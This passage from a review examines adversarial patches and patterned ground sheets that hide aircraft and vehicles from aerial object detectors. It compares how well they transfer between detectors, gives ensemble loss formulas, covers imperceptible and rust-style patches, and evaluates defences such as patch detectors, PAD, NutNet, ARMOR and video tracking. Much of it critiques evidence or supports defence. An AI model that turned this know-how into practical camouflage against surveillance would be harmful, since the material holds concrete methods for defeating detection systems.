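| YOLOv5n | 58 | 64 | **39** | 66 | 67 | 70 | 68 | 41 | 47 | 67 |
| YOLOv5s | 56 | 69 | 58 | **61** | 70 | 74 | 71 | 35 | 48 | 59 |
| YOLOv5m | 55 | 64 | 52 | 54 | **55** | 63 | 62 | 41 | 41 | 64 |
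| YOLOv5l | 57 | 67 | 58 | 57 | 64 | **54** | 64 | 34 | 43 | 63 |
| YOLOv5x | 53 | 66 | 58 | 61 | 64 | 69 | **63** | 40 | 49 | 65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 53 | 72 | 57 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 74 | **30** | 49 | 58 |
| SSD | 45 | 69 | 54 | 66 | 63 | 71 | 67 | 43 | **45** | 63 |
| Swin-based | 47 | 72 | 62 | 71 | 70 | 73 | 70 | 47 | 52 | **58** |
| Average from others, beside | 53 | 68 | 56 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 68 | 41 | 47 | 63 |
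| Average from others, on | 26 | 72 | 80 | 74 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 47 | 38 | 83 |

Patches used against detectors they were not made for leave a lower AP when placed beside the plane than when placed on it for eight of the ten detectors, all except YOLOv2 and SSD. The difference is largest for YOLOv5n, at 24 points, and the Swin-based detector, at 20. The ground beside the plane therefore looks like the better place for an attacker who expects a newer detector.

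But there is no control for these patches, so the table can't show how much of the loss comes from the pattern.

The figures within a column are also suspiciously similar. The ten patches leave YOLOv3 with between 64 and 72 per cent and SSD with between 41 and 52. YOLOv2 is the clearest exception: its own patch leaves it with 21 per cent, and the others leave at least 45. A detector's own patch is the strongest against it in only five cases out of ten, compared with eight out of ten for patches on the plane. All ten patterns may exploit a weakness that the detectors share, or any garish square next to a plane could do much of the same damage by attracting false boxes or covering a neighbouring plane on a crowded apron. Ten more test runs with random pixels would show which explanation is right for the other detectors.

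### When the training pictures differ too

In *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, Lu and colleagues changed the detector and its training pictures separately. They computed patches on YOLOv3, scaled to each plane, and tested them on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They also trained a copy of each detector on each of three image sets. The table gives the percentage points of AP lost:

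| Target detector and its training pictures | AP without a patch | Patch from the same image set | Patches from the two other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, DOTA | 97.2% | 23.5 | 12.7 and 16.0 |
| YOLOv5, NWPU VHR-10 | 90.6% | 27.4 | 22.7 and 24.3 |
| YOLOv5, RSOD | 92.8% | 20.4 | 15.5 and 21.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, DOTA | 81.5% | 20.5 | 13.9 and 20.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, NWPU VHR-10 | 70.9% | 15.2 | 14.3 and 15.4 |
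| Faster R-CNN, RSOD | 72.0% | 21.4 | 21.2 and 19.9 |

The 15.5 for YOLOv5 on RSOD may be a copying error, because the AP figures used to calculate it are identical to those for a YOLOv3 test elsewhere in the paper.

With shared pictures, YOLOv5 lost 23.8 points of AP on average and Faster R-CNN lost 19.0. Lu and colleagues conclude that patches transfer better between detectors of similar structure. But YOLOv5 started with a much higher AP, and both detectors lost about 25 per cent of their unpatched AP on average, so the experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The benchmark's results for the YOLOv5 family are much better evidence for it.

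When the images also differed, the average loss fell to 18.8 points for YOLOv5 and 17.6 for Faster R-CNN. The loss for Faster R-CNN hardly depends on which patch was used. On RSOD, three patches from three sources lowered its score by 21.4, 21.2 and 19.9 points.

That is what one would expect if the patches worked largely by covering the plane, and there was no random-pattern control to rule this out. In the benchmark of Lian and colleagues, random pixels lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 19 points, though the patches may have differed in size. Covering can explain no more than the drop caused by the weakest patch in each row, provided that patch's pattern didn't help the detector. For Faster R-CNN, that is at most 13.9 of the 20.5 points on DOTA and 19.9 of the 21.4 on RSOD.

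Lu and colleagues also tested patches on YOLOv3 detectors trained on a different image set from the one used to make the patch. A patch made with DOTA images lowered the DOTA detector's score by 48.2 points, while patches made with the other two sets lowered it by 30.0 and 34.0. Across all six pairings of a patch with a detector trained on another set, the transferred patches kept about 65 per cent of the effect of the patch made for that detector. Some of the effect of every patch comes from covering the plane, so the pattern itself must have kept less than 65 per cent of its effect.

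An operator who retrains a public detector on private images might therefore unintentionally weaken a patch by a third or more. An attacker who knows which detector is used but lacks its trained weights has much less than full access.

### Printed grounds and twenty detectors

CBA, a patterned ground placed beneath an aircraft, was tested most widely. In 2023, Lian and colleagues computed a pattern against each of 20 detectors, printed the patterns for their 1:400 model planes, and tested them on other detectors as well. They published scores for each plane on 16 other detectors, using the pattern computed against YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5 model.

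Seven of the 16 detectors missed all 18 planes. Together, the 16 found a plane in 40 of 288 attempts, counting any score of 0.2 or more as a detection. The table shows some of the results; lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Target detector | Average score on its own ground | Average score on YOLOv5n's ground | Planes found on YOLOv5n's ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.26 | 0.13 | 5 |
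| Mask R-CNN | 0.13 | 0.21 | 6 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Swin-based | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2 |
| ATSS | 0.07 | 0.15 | 7 |
| TOOD | 0.00 | 0.08 | 5 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0 |

The ground pattern made for YOLOv5n hid all 18 planes from VarifocalNet, while the pattern made for VarifocalNet hid three. It also worked better against Faster R-CNN than the pattern made for that detector, so the searches against those two detectors must have missed a better pattern. Three planes accounted for half of the 40 detections. The pattern may have suited their shape or position less well, in which case the results depended on the plane as well as the detector.

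Other patches computed on YOLOv5n transferred poorly in print. Across the same 16 detectors, the average score was 0.65 with patches on the planes and 0.88 with patches beside them, compared with 0.07 on the patterned ground. In the edited images, patches beside the plane had transferred better to most newer detectors, but they lost that advantage in print, at least when computed on YOLOv5n. The comparison is somewhat unfair to patches on the planes, because YOLOv5n had produced one of the weakest such patches in the edited images.

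A patterned ground can also transfer badly if it is computed on the wrong detector. Lian and colleagues were surprised to find this with YOLOv2. They suggest that a poor detector has learned too little to produce a patch that works on stronger ones. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with their earlier benchmark, in which the finer YOLOv2 patch was the strongest of all against Faster R-CNN and SSD.

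It isn't clear how much of this transfer is due to the computed pattern, because there was no comparison with a random pattern on the ground. A different sheet the size of an airliner might well transfer too, if part of the effect comes from replacing the familiar apron with a surface that wasn't in any detector's training images.

### One patch computed on several detectors

An attacker who can't choose between detectors can use several at once. At each step the software pastes the patch into the same pictures, runs every detector on them and adds up their losses:

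L(P) = w₁ · S₁(P) + w₂ · S₂(P) + … + w_K · S_K(P) + γ · TV(P).

Here S_k(P) is the score detector *k* gives to objects carrying patch P, w_k is the weight of that detector, and the last term is the usual smoothness penalty. The gradient of this sum favours changes that lower the score on most of the detectors, while changes that help against one detector but hurt against another tend to cancel out. The aim is a patch that also works on detectors outside the group.

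A patch can have a low total score across several detectors and still fail on one of them, just as it can have a low average score across many kinds of light and still fail in one. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use could guard against this by minimising the highest score instead of the sum.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimise a patch for road scenes over several detectors to exploit weaknesses they share. For aircraft, Lu and colleagues named training on several detectors as future work in 2021. The dual-ensemble method of 2025 uses two detectors, but gives each its own segment of a patterned ground sheet. This avoids conflicts between the detectors but leaves only part of the sheet made for each.

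Judging by the benchmark, training a patch on YOLOv5m and YOLOv5l as well as YOLOv5x should gain little, since their patches already work almost equally well on one another. Pairing a YOLO detector with Faster R-CNN would be more useful, because patches made for either one are clearly weaker on detectors related to the other. Using more detectors takes more computing time, as every training step has to run all of them. Adhikari and colleagues needed 30 hours for one detector, so five similar ones would take about six days.

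A fair test of transfer must use a detector that was not used to optimise the patch. If a patch optimised on five detectors works on those five, this is success with full access and doesn't show that the patch transfers. The test detector should also belong to a different model family and have been trained on different images, or the test will repeat the favourable conditions of the 2022 benchmark.

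### Newer detectors

The 20 detectors in the CBA trial all date from 2021 or earlier. None uses a DETR-type design, rotated boxes to fit aircraft at an angle, or a foundation model (a very large network pretrained on general images). Woo and Lee (2026) compute and test their patches only on YOLOv3. The evidence on more recent designs comes mostly from street-level photographs of people, so it is at best a rough guide to how patches would perform in aerial images.

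Bayer and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests. They computed ten patches on each of 28 detectors, including YOLO versions 7 to 10, the related YOLO-NAS, and RT-DETR, a faster version of DETR. Most of these detectors have no objectness score, so they lowered the highest class score instead. YOLOv10 makes two sets of predictions during training, one with duplicate boxes and one without, and the patch had to lower the highest score in both.

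Patches computed on larger detectors generally transferred better than those from smaller detectors in the same family. The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 detectors produced the patches that transferred best and were also the hardest to fool. Patches from RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS transferred poorly. Patches from most other families degraded YOLO-NAS more than its own did. This matches the odd results for aircraft, but here each detector had ten patches instead of one. Some detectors seem to be poorly suited to computing patches, whether or not they are easy to fool.

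These results probably overstate how well patches transfer to aerial detectors. All 28 detectors were trained on COCO, and each patch was a square three-quarters as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. Such a patch covers more than a fifth of a box that is two and a half times as tall as it is wide, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for the patches Adhikari and colleagues put on planes.

Among the controls, plain mid-grey squares unexpectedly lowered the performance of every detector, while random pixels had a negligible effect on one of the two sets of test photographs. Bayer and colleagues suspect that the grey squares work because training software often fills empty parts of an image with the same grey. If so, a grey patch might work against almost any detector trained that way, without any computation to design it. This explanation would fit Shrestha and colleagues' result, in which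 a plain grey square hid 8.2 per cent of vehicles from a segmentation network.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports better transfer, with patches that work well across versions of YOLO and between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions. Its targets are also people, who appear much larger to the camera than a car does to a drone.

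Quaranta's (2025) master's thesis from Turin, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, tested ten published patches, five of them from Adhikari and colleagues' paper on aircraft. He pasted them onto pictures of drones rather than aerial images of vehicles or planes, and they transferred poorly. The three most effective patches all came from the aircraft paper. They lowered mAP (on a scale from 0 to 1) by at most 0.10 on YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 and by up to 0.23 on YOLOv5.

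The targets in these pictures are drones in flight, not vehicles or planes seen from above. The detector, the object and the viewpoint all changed at once, and Quaranta had to copy the patches from the published paper and enlarge them. The weak results are therefore poor evidence of how the same patches would perform against a current detector in overhead images of an airfield.

Quaranta's most useful result comes from a hand-drawn patch. He noticed that the three best patches all had rings around something like an eye, so he drew three such eyes by hand. On the YOLOv5 detector that the published patches had degraded most, the drawing lowered mAP by 0.19, compared with 0.17 to 0.23 for the three computed patches, so a rough drawing was enough to reproduce most of whatever effect carried over to that detector.

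## Detecting the patch itself

Patches computed for aircraft tend to look alike, which is why Quaranta could imitate three of them by hand. The resemblance also helps defenders, who can train a second detector to find the patches themselves. Van Etten argued in 2022 that this undermines patches as camouflage. A gaudy square may be easier to find than the vehicle it hides, and finding it reveals the vehicle's position. In 2020, Adhikari and colleagues were already working on a tool to flag suspected patches for an operator to judge.

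### Two tests of a patch detector

Van Etten first took ten published patches, some designed to hide people and the others aircraft. He pasted them onto 1,667 tiles from RarePlanes, a set of satellite images, and trained a detector based on YOLO to find them. Van Etten's blog post *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* adds that he varied their size and position at random. He scored the detector with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

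F1 = 2 · *P* · *R* / (*P* + *R*).

A detector that finds every patch and raises no false alarms scores 1. On 1,029 further images, this one scored 0.999.

The software recognised the ten patches almost perfectly, but it had been trained on the same ten, so the test doesn't show whether it would recognise a new one. The patches were also digital, without the dull colours of a print or the haze of a real satellite image.

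In a second, harder experiment, Van Etten trained a detector to find buses, cars, trucks and vans in the VisDrone images, and it reached a mean F1 of 0.55. He computed 24 patches against it, trained a patch detector on ten of them, and tested that detector on all 24. The patches lowered the mean F1 for vehicles to 0.38, but the patch detector found the patches with a mean F1 of 0.68. Because 0.68 is 24% higher than 0.55, he describes the patches as 24% more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide.

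That percentage is less striking than it sounds because the baseline is low. The vehicle detector had to identify the right class, so calling a van a car counted as a mistake, while the patch detector apparently only had to find a patch of any kind. Cars alone had an F1 of 0.72, slightly higher than the patch average of 0.68. Even so, the patch detector's score is a problem for anyone relying on a patch.

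The patch detector also recognised most of the patches that were not in its training set. The ten it was trained on averaged 0.75, and twelve of the other fourteen averaged 0.73. However, all 24 were made with the same software, vehicle detector and image set, so they may share a style that another group's patches would lack.

The remaining two patches, both black and white, scored only 0.13 and 0.12. One of them was also the most effective of all 24 at hiding vehicles, lowering vehicle F1 to 0.25. The other lowered it to 0.38.

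Van Etten suspects that the patch detector missed these two because it had trained on coloured patches. A coloured patch with the same size, opacity and loss as the stronger one scored 0.80, which supports his explanation. But six other patches with "gray" in their names, two of them in the training set, scored between 0.61 and 0.89. Either those names do not describe the finished colours, or something besides colour made the two missed patches unlike those in the training set.

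### Size and opacity

Van Etten also made some patches partly transparent, in the hope of making them harder to find. For each pixel, his software calculates

new colour = α · patch colour + (1 − α) · vehicle colour,

where α is the opacity. At α = 1 the patch hides the paint completely, and at α = 0 it is invisible. The patches ranged in opacity from 0.3 to 1 and in size from 12 to 30 per cent of the vehicle's area. The table averages his results by size, leaving out the two black-and-white patches:

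| Patch size | Number of patches | Vehicle F1 with patch | Patch F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 16% | 4 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 7 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 8 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

Larger patches hide vehicles better but are easier to find, partly because they cover more pixels. On a vehicle 34 pixels across, the median for VisDrone's labelled objects, a square patch covering 25 per cent of the area is 17 pixels wide, and one covering 12 per cent is about 12. Increasing opacity has a similar but smaller effect. Among the patches covering 25 per cent, raising the opacity from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered vehicle F1 from 0.36 to 0.29 and raised patch F1 from 0.79 to about 0.88.

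The paper lists negative correlations between detectability and both size and opacity, which contradicts its text. The table above shows a positive relationship with size.

Van Etten judges each patch as camouflage by the higher of the two F1 scores, since an operator could run both detectors. By this measure, 19 of the 24 patches left the vehicle more exposed than no patch. Only four brought the score below 0.55. Two of those were small or faint enough to be hard to find, but they lowered the score only to 0.49. The other two were the black-and-white patches, which were neither especially small nor faint.

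Van Etten's data give little support to his conclusion that camouflage should put stealth first and favour smaller, more translucent patches. Among the patches covering 25 per cent of the vehicle, the faintest kept about 70 per cent of the effect of those twice as opaque, but the patch detector still found it easily. The coloured patches that were hard to find did little to hide vehicles. The two black-and-white patches escaped detection because the patch detector had not been trained on their style, an advantage that could disappear once someone adds them to its training set.

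A partly transparent patch is also hard to make physically. An ordinary printed sheet is opaque, and a tinted film filters the paint's colour instead of averaging with it, so the same film would look different on a white car than on a blue one.

### Less visible patterns

Another approach is to restrict the pattern itself. Adhikari and colleagues added a penalty for colourfulness to the loss for one of their small aircraft patches:

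L_sal = √(σ²_rg + σ²_yb) + 0.3 · √(μ²_rg + μ²_yb).

Here *rg* is the red value minus the green one, *yb* is the average of red and green minus blue, and σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of each over the patch. A patch made only of greys scores zero. The penalty weakened the patch considerably, and Adhikari and colleagues concluded that colour is important for fooling the detector.

Van Etten's best patch had no colour, so colour is not always necessary. The papers may disagree because their patches differed in size. Van Etten's covered a quarter of the vehicle, while Adhikari and colleagues' covered 1 per cent of the plane's bounding box. A patch that small might be only 6 by 6 pixels, which gives 36 values to choose in grey instead of 108 in colour.

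Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, tried to match each patch to the part of the picture it covers. Their software combines updates that raise Faster R-CNN's detection loss with updates that reduce the colour difference between the patch and the original pixels, using a formula based on human colour vision. They computed a separate patch for each of five everyday photographs of aircraft.

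Their final patch lowered mAP from 100 to 6.7 per cent, about the same as an ordinary patch at 7.3, and its colour difference was 34 per cent smaller. Plain white and black patches lowered mAP only to about 69 per cent, so most of the effect came from the pattern. However, an earlier test shows how quickly that effect fades when the software puts more weight on blending in:

| Colour-matching updates per attack update | mAP | Colour difference |
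|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 2,635 |
| 2 | 36.4% | 1,809 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 854 |

The least visible patch was hardly more effective than a plain white square. The final patch, which Wise and Plested call imperceptible, had a colour difference of 2,855, still more than half that of the white square. The test also favoured the attack, because each patch only had to work in the photograph used to compute it. Wise and Plested did not print the patches or test whether a patch detector could find them.

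Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rust-Style Patch*, give the patch the texture of rust and place it where the detector is most sensitive. They report a success rate of 78 per cent on the overhead images of NWPU VHR-10. In everyday photographs, the rate rose sharply with patch size, from 8 per cent at a size of 6 per cent to 62 per cent at 10.2 per cent and 96 per cent at 13.5 per cent. Increasing the size further added almost nothing.

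They measure visibility with structural similarity, which compares the edited picture with the original and equals 1 if the two are identical. The overhead images scored 0.93. This score is a poor substitute for testing with a patch detector, which works without the original and only needs to learn to recognize this kind of rust.

*CamoNet* (2023) hides objects with much fainter changes, but it is a digital attack that edits the recorded image. It cut Faster R-CNN's AP on DOTA from 66 to 1 per cent. In one test, the edits changed pixel values by an average of only about 1.5 out of 255 across the picture, and four standard tools for spotting altered photographs failed to show that it had been edited. AP fell by at least 18.5 points when a different detector analysed the edited images. Changes this faint could not survive as a printed patch, because ordinary variation in light and camera noise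 would swamp them.

The decal-like patches of Shrestha and colleagues might pass for harmless roof markings, but they had almost no effect on object detectors.

### Finding a patch and covering it

A defence can also remove a patch before the detector processes the image. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, do this without training on any known patches. Their method assumes that a patch has little in common with its surroundings, and that its image quality differs from that of the rest of the picture. It works in five steps:

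1. The software slides a small window across the image and calculates how much the contents of each window reveal about its neighbours. A patch should reveal little about the roof around it.
2. It compresses the image again as a JPEG at several quality settings and measures how much each area changes. An area with a different compression history changes by a different amount.
3. It combines the two results into one map, keeps roughly the highest fifth of the values, removes isolated dots and fills small gaps.
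4. A general-purpose segmentation network outlines every region in the image. If more than half of a region lies within the marked area, the software treats it as a patch.
5. It paints those regions black and passes the image to the detector.

In pictures of people, this defence raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 50 to 85 per cent against one printable patch and hardly changed the results on clean images. It did less well against patches designed to look natural, improving YOLOv5s only from 36 to 42 per cent against one of them.

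The second step suits digital experiments better than physical ones. A pasted patch usually has its own compression history, but a camera captures a printed patch and the car in one image and compresses them together. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this cue may be weaker for printed patches and that the first step then matters more.

Patches are also harder to detect in aerial images because places like car parks and building sites are full of small, unrelated objects. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested PAD on overhead pictures of Du and colleagues' side street. In one published example, PAD found only one of two patches and painted it over, but the detector still missed that car. The black square removes the computed pattern but still hides part of the roof.

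### Eleven defences compared

The broadest comparison so far is by Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. It covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors, with 94,000 patched images. The images are everyday photographs and the targets are people, so none of the results come from aerial imagery. The table shows AP for people wearing patches, averaged over the detectors, and the lowest AP in any test:

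| Defence | Method | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31% | |
| NutNet | finds areas unlike those in clean images | 77% | 56% |
| PAD | the five steps above | 76% | 41% |
| NAPGuard | trained patch detector | 76% | 47% |
| LGS | smooths areas with abrupt changes | 72% | 30% |
| SAC | segmentation network trained on patches | 61% | 21% |

PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so one second of drone video at 25 frames per second would take more than 12 minutes to process. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds per image, which is still too slow for live video at that rate on the hardware used.

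Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet restored detection best, leaving the fewest successful attacks. Van Etten's patch F1 therefore doesn't indicate how well a detector would recover the vehicle. That matters less if an operator checks every patch alarm, because the alarm shows where to look.

Training on a larger, more varied set of patches can greatly improve a defence against unfamiliar ones, but the benefit depends on the defence. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on such a set, then tested them on two kinds of patch it didn't include. On one kind, retraining raised average precision from 4 to 71 per cent with SAC, but only from 18 to 22 per cent with Adyolo, another trained patch detector.

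Natural-looking patches were the hardest to remove, but they were also weak. Without any defence, two such patches left AP at 71 and 73 per cent, compared with 34 to 44 per cent for three conspicuous ones. Even after PAD had processed the images, AP was lower with the conspicuous patches than with the natural-looking ones. An attacker who accepts a weaker patch to avoid the patch detector may therefore end up worse off.

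These figures are for attackers who ignore the defence. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can account for it when computing the patch, and Zheng and colleagues found that this substantially weakened many defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained relatively robust, partly because its segmentation network is complex and hard to optimise against.

Two of the eleven defences offer mathematical guarantees, but only within strict limits on the size and number of patches. In a test with one patch per image, ObjectSeeker, the better of the two, reached an AP of 69 per cent on YOLOv3, compared with 87 per cent for NutNet. An aerial image with a dozen patched cars could easily exceed ObjectSeeker's limits.

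The researchers also photographed printed patches from 3, 6 and 9 metres. In these photos, PAD did worse than several other defences because it often mistook people for patches. A drone at 40 or 60 metres is much farther away, so the ranking could change again in aerial images.

### Training on patched images

The third kind of defence changes the detector so that a patch has less effect. The direct method, adversarial training, computes new patches against the detector throughout training. Wang and colleagues found this unstable with the few hundred labelled pictures usually available for one site. Their method, ARMOR, uses patches of random pixels instead.

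Training has three phases. The detector first learns from ordinary pictures of the site. In the second phase, the software blacks out everything outside the boxes around the cars and puts a random patch in the middle of each car. The detector then has to recognise a partly covered car without relying on the road or nearby objects. Training on these pictures alone makes it mistake other objects for cars, because it learns that anything not blacked out is a car, so the third phase mixes in complete pictures, also with random patches on the cars.

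The table gives the cars' average objectness scores from two YOLOv3 detectors, one with ordinary training on the site and one trained with ARMOR. The "earlier patch" was computed on the detector before either kind of training, and the "informed patch" was computed with knowledge of the trained detector.

| Pictures | Patch | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | none | 0.96 | 0.92 |
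| Side street | earlier patch | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Side street | informed patch | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Car park, from a drone | none | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park, from a drone | earlier patch | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park, from a drone | informed patch | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Side street, printed | earlier patch | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Printed, with motion blur | none | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Printed, with motion blur | earlier patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

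ARMOR keeps the average score above the usual threshold of 0.5 in every row. The ordinarily trained detector with PAD added reached only 0.48 against the earlier patch on the side street. On clean pictures, ARMOR does worst with motion blur, where the average score falls from 0.95 to 0.65.

Wang and colleagues also tried stronger informed attacks. The most effective lowered ARMOR's average on the side street to 0.48, which would hide a fair number of cars. The side-street test set had only 63 pictures, all from the same place as the detector's training pictures, so the results may be worse at a new site.

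Blacking out the background should also help against strips on the ground, because it makes the detector rely less on a car's surroundings. ARMOR scored 0.78 on average against an existing set of strips, slightly better than it did against the earlier roof patch.

Another result in the paper suggests an even simpler defence, which is to lower the detection threshold. With ordinary training and the informed patch, the cars on the side street had an average score of only 0.14, but AP was still 95 per cent, so the cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the pictures. A lower threshold could have recovered most of them with few extra false alarms. Without training on the site, AP fell to 19 per cent, so this would work only if the detector had been trained on the site.

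### Checking across video frames

Video offers a further check because cars do not vanish between frames. Tracking software estimates a car's speed and direction, predicts where it should appear next, and looks for a detection there. If the detector finds nothing there, the software can keep the track open, search that spot with a lower confidence threshold, or alert an operator.

Even occasional detections can be enough. If a detector finds a patched car in a share *q* of the frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of at least one detection in *n* frames is

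1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 5 per cent and frames are independent, two seconds of video at 25 frames per second give a 92 per cent chance. Real frames are far from independent, especially when both the drone and the car are still, so the actual chance would be lower. It should rise as the drone moves, because a patch's effect changes with the viewing angle.

This check cannot help if the patch hides a car from the detector in every frame, because no track ever starts. Zheng and colleagues compared only defences that process single images. Du and colleagues' outdoor footage would suit a first test if they released the scores for each frame.
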